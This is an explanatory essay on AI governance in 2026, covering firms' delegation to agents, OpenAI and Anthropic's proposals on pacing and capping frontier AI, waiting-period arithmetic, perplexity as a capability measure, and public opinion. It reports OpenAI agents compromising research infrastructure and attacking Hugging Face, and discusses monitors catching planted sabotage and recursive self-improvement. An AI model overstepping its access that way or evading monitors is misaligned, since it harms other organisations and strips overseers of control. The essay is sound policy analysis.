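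Some of these arrangements make it harder to take decisions back, although none of them is a handover. At OpenAI, for instance, several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as researchers turned to agents, and one team stopped holding the sessions. That probably saves everyone time, but colleagues who stop solving each other's problems may find it hard to start again if the agents become unreliable.

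The laboratories are also a poor guide to other companies. By mid-August the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay. The firm that doubled its output spent $856 per developer on Claude Code in a month, and He and colleagues consider its results closer to an upper limit than an average because the firm is so favourable to AI. Software is also unusually easy to test and change back.

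Most firms in the wider economy don't use AI. The share of US firms that told the Census Bureau they do rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok cited in August 2026. These figures don't measure how much authority firms give AI, so a bakery that uses a chatbot to write its advertisements counts as much as a bank that uses one to approve loans.

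Businesses that connect Claude to their own software delegate more to it than people who use its consumer app. On the app, people handed over a whole task in about 45 percent of conversations in November 2025 and worked through it with Claude in 52 percent, according to Anthropic (2026). The share of whole tasks had fallen since the company's previous report. The businesses automated nearly eight in ten of their interactions, eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* reported. Many of those interactions may be trivial, such as sorting emails. But a decision about a customer or an applicant is more likely to be made through a business's software than in a chat window, and the person it affects wouldn't see the conversation.

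### Companies that put people back

Competition gives firms a reason to drop human review, but some have found that people are worth paying for. The payments company Klarna, which had boasted that its chatbot did the work of hundreds of customer-service agents, began recruiting people for that work again in 2025. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality. The same year, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed 45 job cuts it had planned after introducing a voice bot. Both companies had a commercial reason to change course because customers could tell when the service got worse, but someone whom software wrongly refuses a loan may never find out that the decision was wrong.

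Companies that let agents work alone often have people review the output. At Adobe, agents build and check the web pages that show prices in more than 90 countries, and engineers review the finished work. The self-driving company Nuro runs research agents overnight and has staff review the results in the morning. Reviewing finished work may be a better use of people than approving every command, as long as agents don't produce work faster than staff can review it. At Anthropic, human review of code has already become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

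OpenAI has shown that a company can take work back from its agents, at least for a while. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the service it used for training. It then restored the service with tighter restrictions and paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks. In August it restricted work on one powerful model, Astra, because of what the model might be able to do in cyberattacks. Researchers' use of computing power on models of that class fell by 59 percent in the following week, but increased use on other models offset about 85 percent of the decline.

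## Proposals for keeping people in charge

OpenAI's executives chose to take work back from the company's agents in the summer of 2026. On 30 November, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic published essays, a few hours apart, about rules for the whole industry. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants Congress to slow the development of more capable models, while OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want a limit on how far AI may surpass people.

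Both essays address the danger that AI systems will improve too fast for anyone to understand or correct them, and they focus on the most advanced models and the few companies that train them. They leave out most of the ways people already lose control of decisions. For example, a benefits office that abolished its appeals would break neither limit.

### From a promise to a law

Amodei made his first proposal in September, two months after a letter by employees called "Pacing the Frontier". *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his estimate that, within six to twelve months, more capable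 agents with similar faults could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

He proposed three steps. Companies would let independent evaluators work inside their offices, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits, and democratic governments would negotiate with authoritarian ones. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that Anthropic committed itself only to the first, which lets outsiders watch the company but doesn't slow it down. The second step needed an exemption from antitrust law, because rivals who agree to hold back their products closely resemble a cartel.

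The November essay turns to legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He lists five principles for a law, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describe in more detail:

1. Companies assess a new model's risks when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as when they release it. They also disclose serious incidents.
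2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models and audit the companies. Regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk.
3. Every leading company gives independent evaluators roughly the access that an employee has.
4. A company waits 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one. A qualified agency can extend the wait.
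5. Regulators can block models that pass certain levels of capability if their safety hasn't improved to match.

The first principle matters because most rules about AI apply when a company sells a model, and a company can use a model to build its successor without selling that model. The fifth could slow development the most, but Amodei gives no figures for the levels of capability and would leave an agency to set them.

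For years Amodei has hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's good practices to attract staff and customers. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice made them choose Anthropic. He now says nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, because one careless company could endanger everyone. He wants rules as binding as those for aircraft and medicines.

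### How the law could fail

thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the principles but doubts that they have teeth. A risk report is useful when the company that writes it wants to find problems. A company that doesn't could fill the same pages with harmless detail. He says Anthropic itself has already written one safety framework to satisfy a California law and keeps another that it actually works by. Companies also test their models already, so a law that requires tests changes little unless somebody decides what counts as failing.

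According to thezvi, the companies have let evaluators in but, to protect trade secrets, haven't given them everything an employee would see. That is understandable, but it undermines the bank comparison that Amodei relies on, because a bank can't keep its loan book from its supervisor by calling it a trade secret.

Brivael Le Pogam, a start-up founder, worries about the regulator instead. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his complaint that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also thinks that companies with large legal teams would write the rules and then shut out new rivals. Amodei's answer to the second charge is that the law would exempt smaller companies. That protects a start-up like Le Pogam's, which makes AI video, but a company would have to start paying for audits and evaluators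 just as it became a serious competitor to Anthropic.

Other parts of the plan would help Anthropic more directly. Amodei wants stricter controls on chip exports to China and limits on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres, which would hold back some of his rivals whether or not they improved safety. But he also says that obeying the law shouldn't protect AI companies from being sued for carelessness, and that states should be free to pass stricter rules in most areas. AI companies would normally oppose both positions. Leaving states free to act might also help people outside the AI industry, since the laws that have tried to give rejected applicants a human review, such as Colorado's, are state laws.

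### What a waiting period buys

Amodei compares the 60-to-90-day wait to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons to keep a nuclear reaction under control. He wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with no human involvement. During the wait, researchers could study the new model before it helped design anything.

However, research doesn't stop while a company waits, because staff can go on using the previous model. Suppose the next model would take 120 days to develop with the old model's help and 80 days with the new one's. If the company has to wait 60 days, it does half of the work in that time with the old model. The remaining half takes 40 days with the new one. Development takes 100 days instead of 80, so a 60-day wait has cost the company only 20. In general, if the new model makes research *s* times as fast and the old model can't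 finish the job during the wait, then

delay = wait × (1 − 1/*s*).

Here *s* is 1.5, so the company is delayed by a third of the time it waits. If this happened with six models in a row, the total delay would be 120 days.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, get a similar answer from a much more detailed model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They calculate that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, so by his standard these delays are far too short. Forecasts of superintelligence depend on many guesses, so the exact figures aren't very reliable, but the reason for the short delay is simple enough that it would hold under most other guesses.

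A company could shorten the delay further. The wait would apply to a *much* more capable model, so a developer might make several improvements that are each too small to trigger it. Amodei also exempts work on safety. Some of that work is hard to tell apart from ordinary research, since a better way of noticing a model's mistakes can also help train a more capable model.

The best defence of the wait is that an agency could extend it. If researchers discovered a hidden problem in a new model on day 50, the agency could extend the wait from 60 days to 200. Like an official's check of ten random claims before the letters go out, the wait would achieve little by itself but would give somebody a chance to stop the process. The agency would need people who can tell whether a model is dangerous, and AI companies can pay them far more.

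### Anthropic's own fourteen days

Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research meant to make future ones more capable. The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this close to laughable. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he now thinks 85 would have been more accurate. He supposes that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of full self-improvement and a dangerous level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would then add only 84 days, even if all research stopped during each one.

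The company has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that staff used the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems in the company's internal systems. Dozens of technical employees have moved to security work, and more than 100 others will follow. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

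Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* criticizes how Anthropic presented its training delay. It argues that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the training start. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, which listed the delay as a financial risk to investors. Five weeks later, the company presented the delay as evidence of responsibility. It had also released two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

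The prospectus makes the delay more believable, because a company can get into serious legal trouble for inventing facts in one. It also suggests that the delay has a real cost. Investors didn't seem to mind: the shares rose about 7 or 8 percent on the morning the essay was published, although index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons. A voluntary delay is easy to end, since Anthropic alone decides when it is satisfied, and Amodei describes these measures as experiments.

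### A limit on superintelligence

Most safety research is meant to give AI the right aims. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argue that this won't be enough, because even a perfectly aligned system could escape people's control if it were vastly beyond their understanding. Their reasoning resembles John Danaher's objection to public decisions that nobody can follow.

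They propose two principles. The first is that there should be limits on how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people, which can rise as safety techniques improve or people become more capable. The second is that companies should have to show they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass an agreed threshold. Mint's *People must remain in control of future* quotes Altman as admitting that this isn't a natural position for him because he loves technological acceleration, but that he loves "people more".

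The first principle goes further than anything in Amodei's essay. Amodei would let capability rise as long as safety rises with it, whereas OpenAI's limit could in principle stop a model that had passed every safety test. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the company leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do. Altman says society will have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become, but does not explain how it would do so.

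A limit also needs a measurement. OpenAI suggests starting with perplexity, combined with other tests. A language model predicts a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then for a text of *N* tokens

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/N), where *n* = *N*.

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. A lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

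Perplexity is an appealing measure because it improves fairly smoothly as models get larger, while a benchmark stops being informative once models answer every question. But companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two companies' models both give a paragraph an overall probability of one in 2⁴⁰. If the first model splits the paragraph into 10 tokens and the second splits it into 20, their perplexities are 2⁴, or 16, and 2², or 4. The second model looks far better, although both predicted the paragraph equally well. Companies could correct for this by measuring perplexity per character, but they would also have to agree on a secret text that none of them had trained on.

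Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that companies' scores are hard to compare and says that perplexity misses gains from reasoning step by step. That is a large omission, because a model that thinks about a problem for an hour can solve things it couldn't solve immediately. OpenAI has sold reasoning models since 2024, so a limit based mainly on perplexity would omit one of the company's own strengths. Outsiders also can't verify the scores OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

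Perplexity is also a poor measure of how AI compares with people. In 2022, researchers at Redwood Research found that even small language models were better than people at predicting the next token of ordinary web text, though those models could not have run a small shop.

The test OpenAI proposes for the first threshold is more promising. It would directly measure whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. OpenAI has found that this gets harder as models become more capable. If the monitors catch nine out of ten planted acts of sabotage by one model but only five out of ten by its successor, the company has a reason to stop, whatever the models' perplexity.

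Shared standards would also help OpenAI commercially. In September it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models without knowing whether its rivals were being as careful, and it says this put it at a disadvantage. A common rule would spread that burden among companies, but the first companies to propose a standard tend to propose one they can meet.

### Reports to the government and AI that watches AI

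Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, makes a more modest proposal. According to thezvi, it warns about handing AI development to AI and wants companies to tell the government how much of the process they have automated. These reports wouldn't limit anything, but a law against full self-improvement is hard to enforce if officials don't know how close a company has come to it.

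A company could weaken the reports by choosing what to count. If Anthropic reported the share of its research that Claude leads, and OpenAI reported how often people intervene in long tasks, officials couldn't compare the two numbers. The reports would be more useful if they also named the decisions that a person must still make, such as whether to start a training run, and described the last time that person said no.

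Boaz Barak's plan, in which trustworthy AI systems monitor the others, still lacks a way to cap the rate of progress. According to thezvi, Barak thinks people would quickly lose control if the industry stays on its current path.

OpenAI's proposed limits might supply the missing cap, although they aren't ready to use. Even with limits, the monitors in Barak's proposal may all miss the same thing at once if they share a fault with the models they watch, perhaps because the same company trained both. It would be safer to use monitors from different developers and to have people regularly plant faults for them to find.

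### Is any plan stable?

None of these proposals answers Zvi Mowshowitz's objection that, apart from not building superintelligence, no company has a stable alternative to letting AI take charge. He adds in thezvi that company leaders hope to work out a plan later, with help from wiser AI systems.

He calls an arrangement "stable" if it holds even when someone can gain by abandoning it. This is a demanding test. If the rules that keep people in charge have a 2 percent chance of collapsing each year, the chance that they last 50 years is 0.98^50, or about 36 percent. If a collapse is permanent, even rules that look solid in any given year will probably fail within a lifetime.

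The best reply is that the same arithmetic applies to a ban. A treaty against superintelligence would also have to last, and it would get harder to enforce as chips became cheaper and researchers learned to do more with them. People have lived with nuclear weapons since 1945 under arrangements that nobody could have proved stable, and they have improved some of them, for example by installing a hotline after the Cuban missile crisis. Slower AI progress might similarly give people time to replace a weak arrangement with a better one.

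Mowshowitz's argument about consequences is still the stronger one. People may have time to respond if a ban fails and somebody starts building superintelligence, but they may not if control over an existing superintelligence fails. Amodei is more convincing about what governments are likely to agree to, but he could be clearer about what he would want if they agreed. Of his three objections to a pause, only the fear that authoritarian states would get ahead disappears if everyone stops. He doesn't say in his essay whether he would support a pause that included all the relevant countries, and Mowshowitz asks him to.

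### Who decides whether to build it?

Garrison Lovely, who writes Obsolete, complains that companies consult the public on how AI should behave but not on whether to build it. Both November essays fit this description. Altman and Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and leave society to decide how much smarter. Amodei rules out a pause before he states his principles.

One reply is that voters can already elect a Congress that bans superintelligence, without a company organising a consultation first. This would be more convincing if the industry stayed out of elections. Brockman, who co-wrote OpenAI's essay about keeping people in control, also helped launch Leading the Future, the fund for candidates who favour light regulation.

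A stronger reply is that no one country's public can settle the matter alone. If Americans vote to stop and China carries on, Americans will live with a technology they rejected and have less say over it. But that is a reason to negotiate before deciding, not to leave the decision to the companies. Amodei and Altman could also commit to obeying a democratic decision to stop, which would require nothing of them unless the public made one.

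AI companies' own texts suggest that they see the problem of concentrated control. OpenAI's *introducing ai futures* says that "no one company or oligopoly should determine or control the economy". Yet a handful of companies decide how fast to build a technology that is expected to transform the economy, which comes fairly close to that kind of control.

### Voters and governments

Americans are wary of letting AI make decisions about people. In a December 2022 Pew Research Center survey of 11,004 US adults, 71 percent opposed employers using AI to make a final hiring decision and 7 percent favoured it. In a spring 2025 Gallup survey of 3,128 adults, 2 percent fully trusted AI to make fair and unbiased decisions, 29 percent trusted it somewhat, and 60 percent distrusted it.

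Gallup also asked people whether they would rather keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9 percent speed. The question makes caution easy to choose, since it doesn't mention China and few people are against data security. Both surveys predate most of today's AI agents, and neither included a question about whether AI should govern. They show that politicians have little to fear from voters if they regulate AI, but not which of these proposals voters would prefer.

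Politicians have been slower to act than to speak. Governor Wes Moore made the case against a handover more memorably than any chief executive had with his remark about God and dominion, but it doesn't commit him to a waiting period, a limit on capability or anything else. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's call to slow down in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described the call as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

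Both governments have since taken small steps. The United States and China have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and the White House's voluntary accord with AI companies recommends measures similar to Amodei's proposal for evaluators. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, which improves the chances of a law like the one Amodei wants. But Trump could veto it, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in both houses.

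The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slower pace. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four between mid-October and 18 November. Altman had told the UN Security Council that nobody should train a system without a strong case that it would stay under human control, but no law yet requires a company to present that case before training starts.

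Even a good law might not last. Dean Ball, in the lecture on the silent consensus, worries that legal rights will fail once states no longer need people's labour. A government that gets most of its revenue from five AI companies would find it hard to block their next model, even if a 2027 statute allowed it to. If Ball is right, a 60-day waiting period now, while an agency could still extend it against a company's wishes, is worth more than a longer one later.
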